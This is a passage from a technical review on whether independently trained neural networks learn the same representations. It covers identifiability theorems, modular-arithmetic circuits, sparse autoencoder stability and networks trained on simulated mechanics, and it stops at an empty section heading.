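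Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved a related theorem in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018). If two or more hidden quantities are independent and have a probability density, infinitely many one-to-one maps make every new coordinate depend on every old one while leaving the overall distribution unchanged.

Two models could fit the data perfectly and still disagree about which points are close together. Suppose two hidden quantities are independent and each follows the standard normal distribution. Treat each pair of values as a point in the plane, and suppose a twist rotates each point about the origin by ten radians per unit of its distance from the origin. The density of points depends only on that distance, and the twist preserves both distance from the origin and area, so the distribution doesn't change. A model that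 stores the twisted coordinates and untwists them before generating an image produces the same images as one that stores the originals. But two points on the same ray, at distances 1.0 and 1.3 from the origin, are 0.3 apart before the twist and 2.3 apart after it.

Locatello and colleagues acknowledge that real training may not reach such perverse solutions. They also trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven image datasets. The random seed and training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and they found no way to identify the good models without using the true factors as labels.

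There are two known ways to avoid this problem. One is to add a variable, such as a class label or a time index, and assume that the hidden quantities are independent once its value is known. The other is to restrict the mixing function. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) cites a result from the same 1999 paper showing that if two sources are mixed by an angle-preserving function, they can be recovered up to a rotation.

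### What predictions fix

Labels help a great deal. Roeder and colleagues studied models that turn an input *x* into a list of numbers *f*(*x*), give each possible answer *y* its own list *g*(*y*), and make the probability of *y* proportional to exp(*f*(*x*)·*g*(*y*)). Many image classifiers have this form, as do BERT and GPT-3, whose possible answers are words or pieces of words.

The proof starts from the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of answers *a* and *b*, which is (*g*(*a*) − *g*(*b*))·*f*(*x*). If two models make identical predictions, this number is the same for both, for every input and every pair of answers. If *f*(*x*) has *M* entries, *M* suitable pairs of answers give *M* linear equations relating the two models' representations. Solving them gives *f*′(*x*) = *A f*(*x*), where *A* is an invertible matrix that is the same for all inputs.

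The equations have a solution only if the answers are varied enough, which takes at least *M* + 1 of them. GPT-2 easily meets this condition, with about 50,000 possible next tokens and a representation whose width is in the thousands at most. But a crystal model that predicts a missing element has roughly a hundred possible answers, so its predictions can determine at most about 99 dimensions of a 256-dimensional representation. A crystal model that outputs only an energy through a linear last step determines a single direction. Training on forces as well doesn't change this if the model computes forces as slopes of its energy, since two models with the same energy function already have the same forces.

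Even where the theorem applies, the two networks' representations can differ by an invertible matrix. Such a matrix preserves the information a linear probe can recover, but it can change distances and nearest neighbours. The theorem also covers only the layer just before the output.

### Nearly equal predictions

No two trained networks make identical predictions, so in practice it matters whether networks with nearly identical predictions have nearly matching representations. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that they need not. They measured closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two models assign the same probabilities and which standard training objectives reduce.

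Their counterexample starts with a classifier whose inputs form one cluster per label. A second classifier has the same clusters, rearranged so that no linear map takes one layout to the other, with its answer vectors moved to match. Lengthening all the answer vectors makes both models more certain of the same correct labels, so their predictions converge while the clusters stay where they are. In a simulation, a sixfold increase in length cut the divergence between their predictions from 0.89 to 0.0001. A similarity score that is unaffected by invertible linear maps, and would be 1 if such a map related the two representations, never rose above 0.001.

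The evidence from trained networks is less extreme. Nielsen and colleagues trained image classifiers with two-dimensional representations on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In one run the trucks lay between the cars and the ships, and in another between the cars and the horses. The two runs had almost the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18), and their linear similarity was 0.55. But the divergence between their predictions was not small, at about 1.1. These runs show that networks can perform equally well without having matching representations. Only the constructed models show that this can also happen when the predictions are nearly equal.

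The divergence misses disagreements about unlikely answers. Two models may both be 99.99% sure that a picture shows a cat but disagree completely about whether a spaceship is less likely than a chair, and the geometry of their representations depends on such comparisons. Nielsen and colleagues therefore defined a stricter distance that compares log-probabilities across all answers. They proved that if this distance is at most *ε*, a measure of representational mismatch that runs from 0 to 1 is at most 2*Mε*, where *M* is the number of dimensions. With 256 dimensions, the bound is informative only when *ε* is below about 0.002. The CIFAR-10 models had only two dimensions and were still too far apart for the bound to apply. In experiments on small synthetic tasks, wider networks were closer together on both measures. This gives some support to the capacity hypothesis, but the theorem doesn't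 explain it.

Cifuentes (2026), in *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers*, gives a more encouraging result about models of change over time. The paper treats a world model as a machine with hidden states that takes in actions and gives probabilities for what happens next. In general, two such machines with the same behaviour can have quite different internal structure, and allowing for a small error doesn't help. But if the states live in a vector space, a finite number of dimensions suffices, and each machine uses as few as possible, then machines with nearly the same behaviour have nearly the same structure, up to a linear change of coordinates. The structural mismatch grows only in proportion to the difference in behaviour. A similar result holds for machines whose next state is fully determined by the last state, the action and the outcome. Cifuentes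 offers the theorem as support for convergence, assuming that trained networks contain such machines, and notes that no experiment has yet looked for the linear kind.

### A proof of perfect agreement

Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, analyze a model in which two networks of different depth and width, trained on different versions of the same data, learn the same representation at every layer, apart from rotation and overall scale.

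The model is a deep linear network, a chain of weight matrices with no nonlinear steps between them. Fixed invertible matrices before and after the chain represent the rest of a larger network. Network A receives each input multiplied by one invertible matrix and network B receives it multiplied by another, roughly as two instruments might record one object. Both learn to predict the same labels, which are a linear function of the original input plus random noise.

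Almost all the best-fitting solutions disagree, since inserting an invertible matrix and its inverse between any two layers doesn't change the output. The agreement must therefore come from something other than the fit to the data, which in this proof is a side effect of the training method. Stochastic gradient descent changes the weights in finite steps, using a few examples at a time. To a first approximation, this minimises the usual loss plus a small multiple of the average squared gradient of the loss on single examples. Because the labels are noisy, that added term isn't zero even at the best fit, and it differs between solutions that fit equally well.

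In a network of two layers with one unit each, the output is *w*₂*w*₁*x*. If the best fit is *w*₁*w*₂ = 6, the gradient for each weight is proportional to the other weight, so the extra term is proportional to *w*₁² + *w*₂². This sum is 37 for the weights 1 and 6, 13 for 2 and 3, and 12, the minimum, when both weights equal √6. With many units, the same trade-off balances adjacent layers in every direction. Ziyin and Chuang show that the balance and best-fit conditions together determine the representation up to rotation and scale, and that it doesn't depend on the matrices that made the two networks different.

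The agreement is perfect but not very informative. The intermediate layers are all rotations, and they match because, as Ziyin and Chuang put it, they "do not do much meaningful computation". The proof also compares the minima of the corrected loss and does not show that training reaches them.

Ziyin and Chuang list six ways to break the result. Two concern the data. Agreement fails if each network's inputs contain extra features of their own that matter for the labels, or if the networks learn differently transformed labels. The other four concern training:

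- Gradient flow, an idealised method with infinitely small steps, has no extra term, so each network keeps a trace of its starting weights.
- Weight decay selects a different solution, one that depends on the form of the input. The dependence is strongest in the early layers and disappears at the output.
- Training may get stuck at a solution that is not the best fit.
- The matching solution may lie where the loss curves too sharply for finite steps to settle.

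A further condition, that the remaining error must not depend on the input, is hard to meet in physics. Energies from a quantum-mechanical calculation contain hardly any random noise, and a network's error on them depends on the crystal. If a network fitted such labels exactly, the gradient on every example would be zero at every best-fitting solution, and the extra term could not favor one solution over another.

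Ziyin and Chuang conclude that convergence in their model has none of the three causes that Huh and colleagues proposed. That is clearly right for multitasking and capacity, but for simplicity it depends on what the word means. All the solutions compute the same function, so none is simpler as a function. However, the solution that training selects has the smallest gradients, and a preference that comes from the training method is close to what Huh and colleagues meant by simplicity without an explicit penalty.

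### Repeated runs and different objectives

Shi and colleagues proved two theorems about narrower cases, and then tested both on ordinary networks, where several of the predictions failed.

Their first theorem concerns a linear autoencoder, which compresses an input with one matrix and reconstructs it with another. Under gradient flow, a certain difference between the two matrices stays constant during training. In the two-weight example, this quantity is *w*₁² − *w*₂². A run that starts at 3 and 1 keeps it at 8 and ends near 3.35 and 1.79, while a run that starts at 1 and 1 ends with both weights near 2.45. The two runs produce the same outputs from different hidden values. With one unit, the hidden values differ only in scale, but with many units each direction gets its own scale, which changes the distances. More data doesn't remove this difference, because it comes from the starting weights.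 In simulations with plain gradient descent, none of 48 pairs of runs agreed on neighbours or distances at any finite sample size. With weight decay, runs agreed reliably from 4,096 examples upwards. The subspace of directions that the autoencoder keeps became reproducible under every training method.

Weight decay restores agreement in Shi and colleagues' result and destroys it in Ziyin and Chuang's 2025 proof, but the two results are compatible because the inputs were set up differently. Shi and colleagues gave both runs inputs in the same form, while Ziyin and Chuang transformed the inputs differently for each network. Weight decay lets that difference show in the hidden layers.

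The second theorem applies to Huh and colleagues' contrastive learners when one is trained with InfoNCE and the other with the spectral contrastive loss. Both learn which inputs belong together, but they turn this relation into distances by different formulas. If the InfoNCE learner gives two inputs a squared distance *D*, the spectral learner gives them 2(1 − e^(−*D*/2*t*)), where *t* is a setting called the temperature. At *t* = 0.5, squared distances of 1 and 4 become 1.26 and 1.96. The distances keep their order but not their proportions, as the Aristotelian hypothesis describes. So the identical distances in the 2024 argument depend on the choice of objective as well as on the world. Learners also need many examples to agree on the order. With just eight test inputs, no pair of learners agreed on the full order after about 270 million examples, and 94 of 96 pairs did after about 17 billion.

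Shi and colleagues recorded their predictions before training networks on CIFAR-5m, a large set of small synthetic photographs. They predicted that runs without weight decay would not reliably agree on neighbours, but at 250,000 images all 96 pairs agreed. If the second theorem carried over, networks trained with the two contrastive objectives would have shared neighbours, but at 500,000 images all 64 pairs disagreed. Undoing the predicted distortion removed only 15% of the mismatch left after the best straight-line fit. The researchers correctly predicted that weight decay makes runs agree on distances as well.

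These failures don't contradict the proofs, because the networks didn't meet the proofs' assumptions. But they mean that nobody can yet use the architectures, data and objectives of two real scientific models to calculate whether the models will agree.

### Two correct encodings of an oscillator

Physics adds a freedom of its own, because one system often has several complete and correct descriptions. The unit oscillator, a mass of 1 on a spring of stiffness 1, is about the simplest example. One encoding of its state is the position *q* and the momentum *p*. Another is the energy *E* and the phase *φ*, an angle that records how far the mass has got through its current cycle. At amplitude *a*,

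*q* = *a* cos *φ*, *p* = −*a* sin *φ*, *E* = *a*²/2

In the first encoding, *q* changes at the rate *p* and *p* changes at the rate −*q*. In the second, *E* stays constant and *φ* grows at the rate 1, returning to 0 when it reaches 2π. In both, the present state determines the whole future.

A full cycle is about 6.28, so a state at phase 0.01 has just begun a cycle and a state at phase 6.27 has almost finished one. If both have amplitude 1, they are about 0.02 apart in position and momentum but 6.26 apart in energy and raw phase, nearly as far as two states of equal energy can be. A similar problem occurs close to rest. At amplitude 0.01, two states half a cycle apart differ by 0.02 in position and momentum and by 3.14 in energy and raw phase.

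This affects the similarity scores very differently. For 1,000 states spread evenly around one cycle at amplitude 1, neighbour overlap between the two encodings at *k* = 10 is 0.997, because only the ten states nearest the jump in phase lose any neighbours, but linear CKA is 0.43. A researcher who saw only the CKA might conclude that the two networks had learned different physics. No linear map connects the encodings, because energy depends on the squares of position and momentum.

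Other mechanical systems, like the oscillator, can be described in more than one way. Newton's formulation uses forces, Lagrange's uses positions and velocities, and Hamilton's uses positions and momenta, and all three predict the same motion for such systems. Even converting velocity to momentum requires a nonlinear map if the masses vary, because momentum is mass times velocity and a linear map cannot multiply two entries of a representation.

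Two networks can both model the same system correctly and still fail every test of whether their representations share the same distances. If they do agree on a formulation, the explanation has to lie in the training or in the form of the inputs and outputs, because the physical world allows more than one formulation.

The outputs do constrain the last hidden layer. If a network outputs the next position and momentum through a linear last step, both must be linearly readable from that layer, so a network that works with energy and phase has to convert back by then. If the layer has only two dimensions, any two accurate networks match there up to a linear map. Earlier layers can use either formulation, and Nielsen and colleagues note that identifiability is still an open problem for those layers. Finding out which formulation networks learn there requires experiments, and simulated mechanical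 systems are a natural place to run them.

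## Whether the same mechanisms recur in small networks that have been taken apart

A similarity score compares what two networks compute without showing how they compute it. In a very small network, researchers can often work out the algorithm from the weights. Doing this for many training runs tests the strictest form of universality, which is whether the networks learn the same circuits. These tests usually use a task from the mathematics of symmetry.

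### Composing symmetries

A square looks the same after any of four rotations (counting the one by zero degrees) or four reflections. Doing any two of these in a row has the same effect as doing a single one of the eight, and each can be undone. A collection of operations like this is called a group, and physicists use groups to describe the rotations and reflections of molecules and crystals. In the simplest groups, every element is a rotation of a regular polygon, and combining them is modular addition, or clock arithmetic. On a 12-hour clock, 10 + 3 = 1, because turning the hour hand by ten hours and then three leaves it where turning it by one hour would.

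Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained small networks to compose the elements of seven groups. Two of the groups contained only rotations, two contained rotations and reflections, and three contained rearrangements of five or six objects. Each network receives the labels of two elements, such as 17 and 85, and has to output the label of their composition. The labels are arbitrary, so the network can learn the group's structure only from examples.

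The algorithm that Chughtai and colleagues proposed replaces each element *a* with a matrix *ρ*(*a*), chosen so that composing elements corresponds to multiplying matrices. Every finite group has a limited set of basic ways to do this, called irreducible representations, or irreps. (This is another meaning of "representation", so only the short form appears below.) For the clock, one irrep turns hour *h* into a rotation by 30*h* degrees, and another turns it into a rotation by 150*h* degrees. The irreps of a clock differ in this multiple, which is called the frequency. The algorithm has three steps:

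1. Convert the inputs *a* and *b* into matrices *ρ*(*a*) and *ρ*(*b*).
2. Multiply them to get *ρ*(*ab*).
3. For each candidate answer *c*, multiply the result by the matrix that undoes *c* and add up the diagonal entries. The candidate with the largest sum wins.

The diagonal entries of the matrix for a rotation by *θ* add up to 2 cos *θ*, which is largest when *θ* is zero. To add 10 and 3, the rotations of 300° and 90° combine to 390°, equivalent to 30°. Undoing candidate 1's rotation leaves no rotation and gives a score of 2, while undoing candidate 2's leaves 30° in the other direction and gives 1.73.

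### What recurred across seeds

Chughtai and colleagues examined one network trained on the 120 rearrangements of five objects. It used the "sign" irrep, which records only whether a rearrangement takes an even or odd number of swaps, and the "standard" irrep, which uses 4-by-4 matrices. Of the network's 128 neurons, 7 belonged to the sign irrep, 119 belonged to the standard irrep, and 2 were always off. The algorithm they proposed explained 84.8% of the variance in the output scores, and keeping only the part of the scores it explained reduced the test error by 70%.

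The evidence for the multiplication step was less direct. The product *ρ*(*ab*) accounted for only 11.3% of the variance in the standard neurons, while the matrices of the separate inputs accounted for about 77%. But removing the product destroyed the network's performance, and removing the other parts did no harm.

Chughtai and colleagues distinguished strong universality, in which the same features and circuits arise in all networks trained in similar ways, from weak universality, in which networks share underlying principles but implement them in somewhat arbitrary ways. Their evidence supported the weak form. They trained networks of two architectures, with four seeds for each group, and all of them fitted the algorithm but differed in which irreducible representations (irreps) they used and how many. Across 50 seeds on rearrangements of five objects, the sign and standard irreps were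 the most common, three others appeared less often, and a six-dimensional one never appeared.

Strong universality was very unlikely to hold for modular addition. If the modulus is a prime such as 113, multiplying every number in a correct sum by 5 gives another correct sum. This relabelling turns a network that uses one frequency into an equally good network that uses another, and random starting weights are no more likely to lead to one than the other. All frequencies must therefore be equally likely, whatever the network's size, except for chance differences in which sums the training set contains.

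The irreps of rearrangements aren't interchangeable in this way, and there is a reason networks learn some more often than others. Chughtai and colleagues were puzzled that networks learned the standard irrep much more often than another with matrices of the same size. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that a complete circuit needs at least 25 neurons for the standard irrep and 100 for the other. This minimum number of neurons also predicts how often networks learn the remaining irreps, although the seed still determines the outcome of a given run.

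Two networks can use the same algorithm and still have similarity scores of zero. Suppose both add modulo 59 and each places the numbers on a single circle, the first at frequency 1 and the second at frequency 17. In the first, the nearest neighbours of 0 are 1 and 58. In the second, they are 7 and 52, because 17 × 7 is one more than a multiple of 59. Neighbour overlap at *k* = 2 is zero, and so is linear CKA. Real networks use several circles, which raises the scores if some frequencies coincide. Two networks with five equally large circles each, sharing one frequency, would have a CKA of 0.2.

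### Matrices or cosets

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained the same kind of network on rearrangements of five and six objects and reached a different conclusion. They found no evidence that the networks multiply matrices, apart from products of +1 and −1 in the sign irreducible representation.

Card shuffles can illustrate the mechanism that Stander and colleagues found. Suppose someone shuffles five cards twice, and we want to know whether the card in position 1 ends up in position 5. It does if the first shuffle moves it to some position *m* and the second moves the card at *m* to position 5. One neuron can check this by adding two numbers. The first shuffle contributes 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, depending on where it sends card 1. The second contributes the negative of the value for the position whose card it sends to 5. The two numbers cancel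 exactly when the positions match. If the sum is positive, the neuron fires, which rules out position 5 for that card. Negative sums become zero, so other neurons with reversed signs must detect those cases. The answers to twenty-five such questions, one for each pairing of card and final position, identify the combined shuffle. The shuffles that send card 1 to a particular position form a coset, a block of the group, and Stander and colleagues called these mechanisms coset circuits.

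In 228 trained networks, more than 99% of neurons varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than over the whole group, most of them by a factor of over a million. If the neurons test for zero, they should work better when negative sums become positive instead of zero. Making this change gave more specific support, lowering the average loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. There is no reason to expect this improvement if the networks use the matrix algorithm.

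Wu and colleagues showed that both teams had described individual neurons correctly, but neither had fully explained how the neurons work together. Every network they examined had the properties that the two teams described. In their account, an irrep permutes a finite set of points. For rearrangements of four objects, for example, the points can be the corners of a tetrahedron. A complete circuit has neurons for every pair of points.

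They also tested explanations more strictly, by turning each one into a program that guarantees a minimum accuracy for the network faster than trying every input. Their account guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of 100 networks trained on rearrangements of five objects. It guaranteed nothing for about half, and the coset account guaranteed nothing for any of them. A failed guarantee is weak evidence against an explanation, because the translation into a program may be too pessimistic. But many failures had visible causes, such as missing pairs of points. Some of these networks also had higher loss and larger weights, which suggests training had stopped at an inferior solution.

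The properties of single neurons recurred in every run, but the evidence supports the full circuit in only about half of them. The dispute also shows how much the analysis can depend on who does it. When Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions on a network that could not contain the proposed coset mechanism, the results went in the same direction as before.

### The Clock and the Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, reported two algorithms for addition modulo 59. Both begin by placing the inputs *a* and *b* on a circle. The Clock algorithm is the matrix method for rotations, which multiplies the coordinates of the two points to find the angle of the sum. The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between them. The line from the centre through the midpoint lies at half the angle of the sum, so doubling its angle gives the answer. For a circle of frequency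 *f*, with *w* = 2π*f*/59, the score of candidate *c* is

Clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| · cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The extra factor makes the Pizza algorithm unreliable for inputs on opposite sides of the circle. On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 have their midpoint at the centre, and so do 2 and 8, though the sums are 8 and 10. Networks compensate by using several circles. One Pizza network got 32.8% of sums right with a single circle and 91.4% with three.

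The design of the network influenced which method it learned. Attention, which a transformer uses to weight and combine its inputs, can supply the multiplication that the Clock needs. The Pizza needs only absolute values, which ordinary layers compute easily. When Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of learned attention, networks with strong attention mostly learned the Clock, while those with weak attention mostly learned the Pizza. Wider networks needed stronger attention to learn the Clock.

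Many runs fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers with perfect accuracy had circular embeddings, and only 6–12% of those with two to four layers did. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) nevertheless calls the circle a robust regularity across studies and includes this study among them. Part of the discrepancy may come from the criterion, which required each of the four main directions of variation to be almost a pure wave, so a direction that mixed two frequencies would fail.

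### How many solutions there are

Two papers from 2025 argue that one algorithm underlies the apparent variety. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) compares it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. A prime modulus such as 59 has no exact blocks of numbers that share a remainder, but each frequency gives approximate blocks, made up of numbers close together on its circle. At frequency 17, the block around 0 contains 7, 14, 45 and 52. A neuron's activity narrows the answer to one such block, and the blocks from several frequencies together identify one number.

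McCracken and colleagues tested this on plain networks and on both kinds of transformer, with one to four layers. First-layer neurons were close to the sum of one wave in *a* and one in *b*, and replacing neurons with fitted waves usually preserved perfect accuracy. In deeper transformers, the later layers also needed waves in *a* + *b*. The number of frequencies grew with the logarithm of the modulus in every architecture. McCracken and colleagues conjecture that exact or approximate coset circuits will appear for all groups, but they tested only modular addition.

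In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) re-examined a Clock network and a Pizza network published by Zhong and colleagues, plotting all the first-layer neurons of one frequency together before the nonlinear step. In both networks the points formed the disc of midpoints expected of a Pizza, and two dimensions explained over 99% of the variance. Hundreds of newly trained networks showed the same pattern. Networks given the two inputs side by side, instead of combined, produced a torus in four dimensions. Because the disc is a linear projection of the torus, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue that all of these networks use one family of shapes and that universality may hold after all.

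The evidence that Clock and Pizza networks begin alike is strong. The step from disc to torus is less convincing, because projection loses information. A probe could recover which number came first from the torus layer but not from the disc layer, since swapping *a* and *b* leaves the midpoint unchanged.

How many solutions exist depends on what counts as a difference:

| What has to match | Solutions found for modular addition |
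|---|---|
| Overall strategy of combining approximate blocks | One, in the networks that McCracken and colleagues tested |
| Shape of the first-layer activations at one frequency | Two, the disc and the torus |
| How far the output scores vary with *a* − *b* | A range, with Clock and Pizza near its ends in Zhong and colleagues' measurements |
| The set of frequencies | 118,755 possible sets of five, modulo 59 |

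McCracken and colleagues compare their algorithm to a search procedure that programmers can implement with different data structures. This level of description is a reasonable standard for comparing networks, but agreement gets easier to find as the description becomes more abstract. The 2025 papers strengthen the case for weak universality but don't affect the case against strong universality.

### Features found by sparse autoencoders

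In larger networks, researchers cannot rely on known formulas to interpret the neurons. They often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that reconstructs the first network's activations as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large learned set. Each direction is a candidate feature. But the autoencoder's training also depends on a random seed, so a difference between the features found in two networks may come from the autoencoders rather than the networks themselves.

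To measure this, researchers train two autoencoders on the same network, so any disagreement must come from the autoencoders. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) describes a method that Paulo and Belrose (2025) introduced for comparing the results. The method pairs the two autoencoders' features one to one by the angle between their directions and counts a feature as shared if the cosine similarity with its match exceeds 0.7.

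The share of features that recur across seeds depends heavily on settings. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that after a billion training tokens, about 64% of features were stable across seeds at a sparsity setting of 64, 56% at 128, and almost none at 256. More training data generally increased stability at the two lower settings. A low rate of recurrence is therefore not, by itself, evidence that two networks have learned different things.

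In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and preserve the network's predictions. Unstable features had little individual effect and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text. In a synthetic test with known features, some groups of directions could be recovered as a whole but not individually. In modular addition, for example, each circle lies in a well-defined plane, but the two axes can point anywhere within that plane, so two autoencoders could find the same plane without sharing any direction in it.

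Like similarity scores, a comparison of features from two networks needs a baseline. The baseline here is the share of features that recur when the autoencoder is retrained on the same network with only its seed changed. Angles between feature directions are meaningless when the networks' axes are unrelated, so features have to be matched either by their activity on the same inputs or after fitting a map between the two spaces.

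### From group tables to physical data

These experiments show that networks can learn a symmetry that nobody built in. In the networks that Wu and colleagues could explain, the output scores respected the group's structure in both inputs, although the architecture did not require it. An interatomic potential without built-in rotational symmetry might also learn that symmetry from examples, but a group table is much easier to learn from. The table is finite and free of noise, and the training set can cover most of it (Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained on 90% of all pairs). Physical rotations are continuous, and a potential also has to learn how energy depends on the elements and the distances between atoms, which group theory does not determine.

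Modular addition is an unusually hard test of convergence in one respect. Relabelling the numbers leaves the task unchanged, so its frequencies are interchangeable. Swapping hydrogen and oxygen throughout a dataset, however, would make most of its energies wrong, so physical data may favour one solution. It may also favour none, since an oscillator has several correct encodings. Small differences in architecture or in the resources each encoding requires could then determine which one a network learns, as they did for the irreps and for the Clock and the Pizza.

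## Repeated training on simulated mechanics

Simulated pendulums and planets follow laws of motion that physicists know exactly, so researchers can train a network on them and compare what it has learned with those laws. They can then train it again from another random seed and compare the two runs. Both runs could produce the same number of variables for a system but different variables, or the same variables combined in different laws.

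### Counting the variables in a video

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data*, tried to find a system's variables from nothing but video of it. (The journal version appeared in 2022 as *Automated discovery of fundamental variables hidden in experimental data*.) Their nine systems included a single pendulum, a double pendulum, in which a second arm hangs from the end of the first, a lava lamp and a fire. Each video frame contains 49,152 numbers, one for each pixel and colour. Two numbers are enough to describe a single pendulum, its angle and its angular velocity, and four describe a double pendulum. The method has three steps:

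1. Train a network to predict the next two frames from the current two, passing everything through a much narrower layer. It needs two frames because a single picture doesn't show speed.
2. Estimate the dimension of the set of points that this layer produces. On a curve, doubling the radius around a point doubles the number of other points inside it. On a surface the number quadruples, and in four dimensions it grows sixteenfold.
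3. Train a second network to squeeze the layer's output through exactly that many numbers and then reconstruct it. Chen and colleagues call these numbers neural state variables.

The estimate in step 2 is rarely a whole number. For the double pendulum it was 4.7 according to Science Times (2022), while *Aligning AI-driven discovery with human intuition* (2024) gives 3.52 for the same method. Chen and colleagues round to the nearest even integer, reasoning that positions and velocities come in pairs, so both estimates become 4. This rule can hide an error of almost one variable. It also relies on knowledge of physics, which the method was supposed to do without, and it would fail for the flow behind a cylinder, which has three variables according to *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* (2024). The newer method in *Aligning AI-driven discovery with human intuition* does better,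 with an unrounded estimate of 4.02 for the double pendulum.

Columbia Engineering, the researchers' own school, reported that restarting the program gave the same number of variables every time, but the variables themselves differed. This is thin evidence, because the school did not say how many restarts there were or how much the variables differed, and the main text of the 2021 paper contains no such comparison. Still, the result is expected, because the second half of the network in step 3 can undo any invertible scrambling by the first half.

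The learned variables approximately encode the textbook ones. Chen and colleagues trained a small network to predict angles and velocities from the learned variables, using labels for 30% of the data. The error in the angle was about 6° for the single pendulum and 10° for each arm of the double pendulum. The same number of principal components, the directions in which the wide layer's output varies most, gave errors of about 17° or more. The network's mapping from learned to textbook variables is nonlinear and somewhat inaccurate, and fitting it requires measurements of the textbook variables.

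Part of the disorder is avoidable. The two 2024 papers show that the original method's variables can jump during smooth motion, much as an oscillator's phase jumps from 2π to 0. Both papers obtain smoother variables, in one case by adding explicit constraints during training. But smoothness doesn't make the variables unique. For example, if θ is a pendulum's angle, θ and θ³ + θ both change smoothly. *Aligning AI-driven discovery with human intuition* also notes that its variables don't directly match the standard ones.

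### One network that can hold two theories

In the video experiments, the law of motion was hidden inside a network. Fu, Liu and Tegmark (2025), in *Do Two AI Scientists Agree?*, made it visible by giving the network a set of possible laws. The network has to predict a body's acceleration from its position *x* and velocity *y*.

A Hamiltonian theory starts from the total energy, *H* = *T* + *V*, where *T* is kinetic and *V* is potential energy. A Lagrangian theory starts from the difference, *L* = *T* − *V*. Each has its own rule for turning the function into an acceleration. With subscripts for derivatives (*H*ₓ is the slope of *H* as *x* changes), the rules in one dimension are

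Hamiltonian: acceleration = −*H*ₓ

Lagrangian: acceleration = (*L*ₓ − *L*ₓᵧ*y*) / *L*ᵧᵧ

For a unit mass on a spring of stiffness 1, *T* is *y*²/2 and *V* is *x*²/2, and both rules give an acceleration of −*x*. This form of the Hamiltonian rule assumes that velocity equals momentum, which is true for a unit mass at speeds far below that of light.

Fu and colleagues' network learns a separate function *S*(*x*, *y*) for each physical system, with no prescribed form. A final layer shared by all the systems computes derivatives of *S* and predicts the acceleration as a weighted sum of terms built from them. Each term is one of four vectors (*x*, *y* and the two first derivatives of *S*) multiplied by zero, one or two of six matrices, which are the second derivatives of *S* and their inverses. That makes 4 + 24 + 144 = 172 terms. A purely Hamiltonian network would put all its weight on *S*ₓ, and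 a purely Lagrangian one would use only the two terms in the Lagrangian rule. Training penalizes the use of many terms.

One network trained only on the spring gave weight to 42 terms, although a single term is enough to express the answer. If *S* is quadratic, its second derivatives are constants, so dozens of terms are the same quantity multiplied by different numbers.

The researchers then added systems one at a time, training for 10,000 steps on all the systems so far. They started with the spring, then added a pendulum, a body falling straight towards a sun, a spring at relativistic speeds, and two invented variations on the relativistic spring. They repeated the whole sequence with 1,000 seeds. The average number of important terms fell with each addition, as the multitask hypothesis predicts. In one run they examined closely, the number used for the spring dropped from 20 to 6 as the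 network went from one system to four.

Which networks failed depended on the seed. One failed when the pendulum was added, another at gravity, and another at the relativistic spring, while some that failed early recovered after training on more systems. Networks trained on the same systems also came to rely on different terms depending on which systems came first. Those that began with the spring kept relying on multiples of *x*, while those that began with harder systems relied more on *S*ₓ and *y*.

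### From Hamiltonian to Lagrangian

To classify the theories, Fu and colleagues approximated each learned *S* as a multiple of *T* plus a multiple of *V*. They counted a network as Hamiltonian if the two multiples had the same sign and as Lagrangian if the signs were opposite. More than 90% of networks were Hamiltonian when trained on only the spring, or on the spring and the pendulum. From the third system onwards, the balance shifted to Lagrangian.

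Fu and colleagues concede that the shift is not very surprising, because their choice of coordinates rules out an accurate Hamiltonian. At relativistic speeds momentum is no longer proportional to velocity, and the network receives only the velocity. That explains the last three systems, but not why the shift began with gravity, where the body has unit mass and moves at ordinary speed, so the Hamiltonian rule works.

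In a stricter test, the researchers checked whether the network's weighted terms could be regrouped into the two terms of the Lagrangian rule, computed from the network's own *S*. They scored the match by *R*², the share of variation explained, which is 1 for a perfect fit.

| System | Lagrangian rule | Hamiltonian rule |
|---|---|---|
| Relativistic spring | 0.9999 | 0.9995 |
| First invented system | 0.98 | 0.82 |
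| Second invented system | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Double pendulum | 0.97 | 0.73 |

The relativistic spring doesn't separate the theories, but the double pendulum does so fairly clearly. Fu and colleagues also suggest that the 172 terms contain no third description of mechanics. That can't be right, at least in one dimension, because the single term *x*/*S*ᵧᵧ can reproduce practically any law of motion if the network learns an *S* for which *S*ᵧᵧ equals *x* divided by the true acceleration. For a pendulum with acceleration −sin *x*, the function *S* = −*xy*²/(2 sin *x*) works for any swing that stops short of the top, and it is neither *T* + *V* nor *T* − *V*. The term *x*/*S*ᵧᵧ is also among the few that survived in the run that Fu and colleagues examined closely. With more dimensions, a single *S* has to satisfy more equations at once, which is harder, so the double pendulum is their best evidence.

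### How far the seeds agreed

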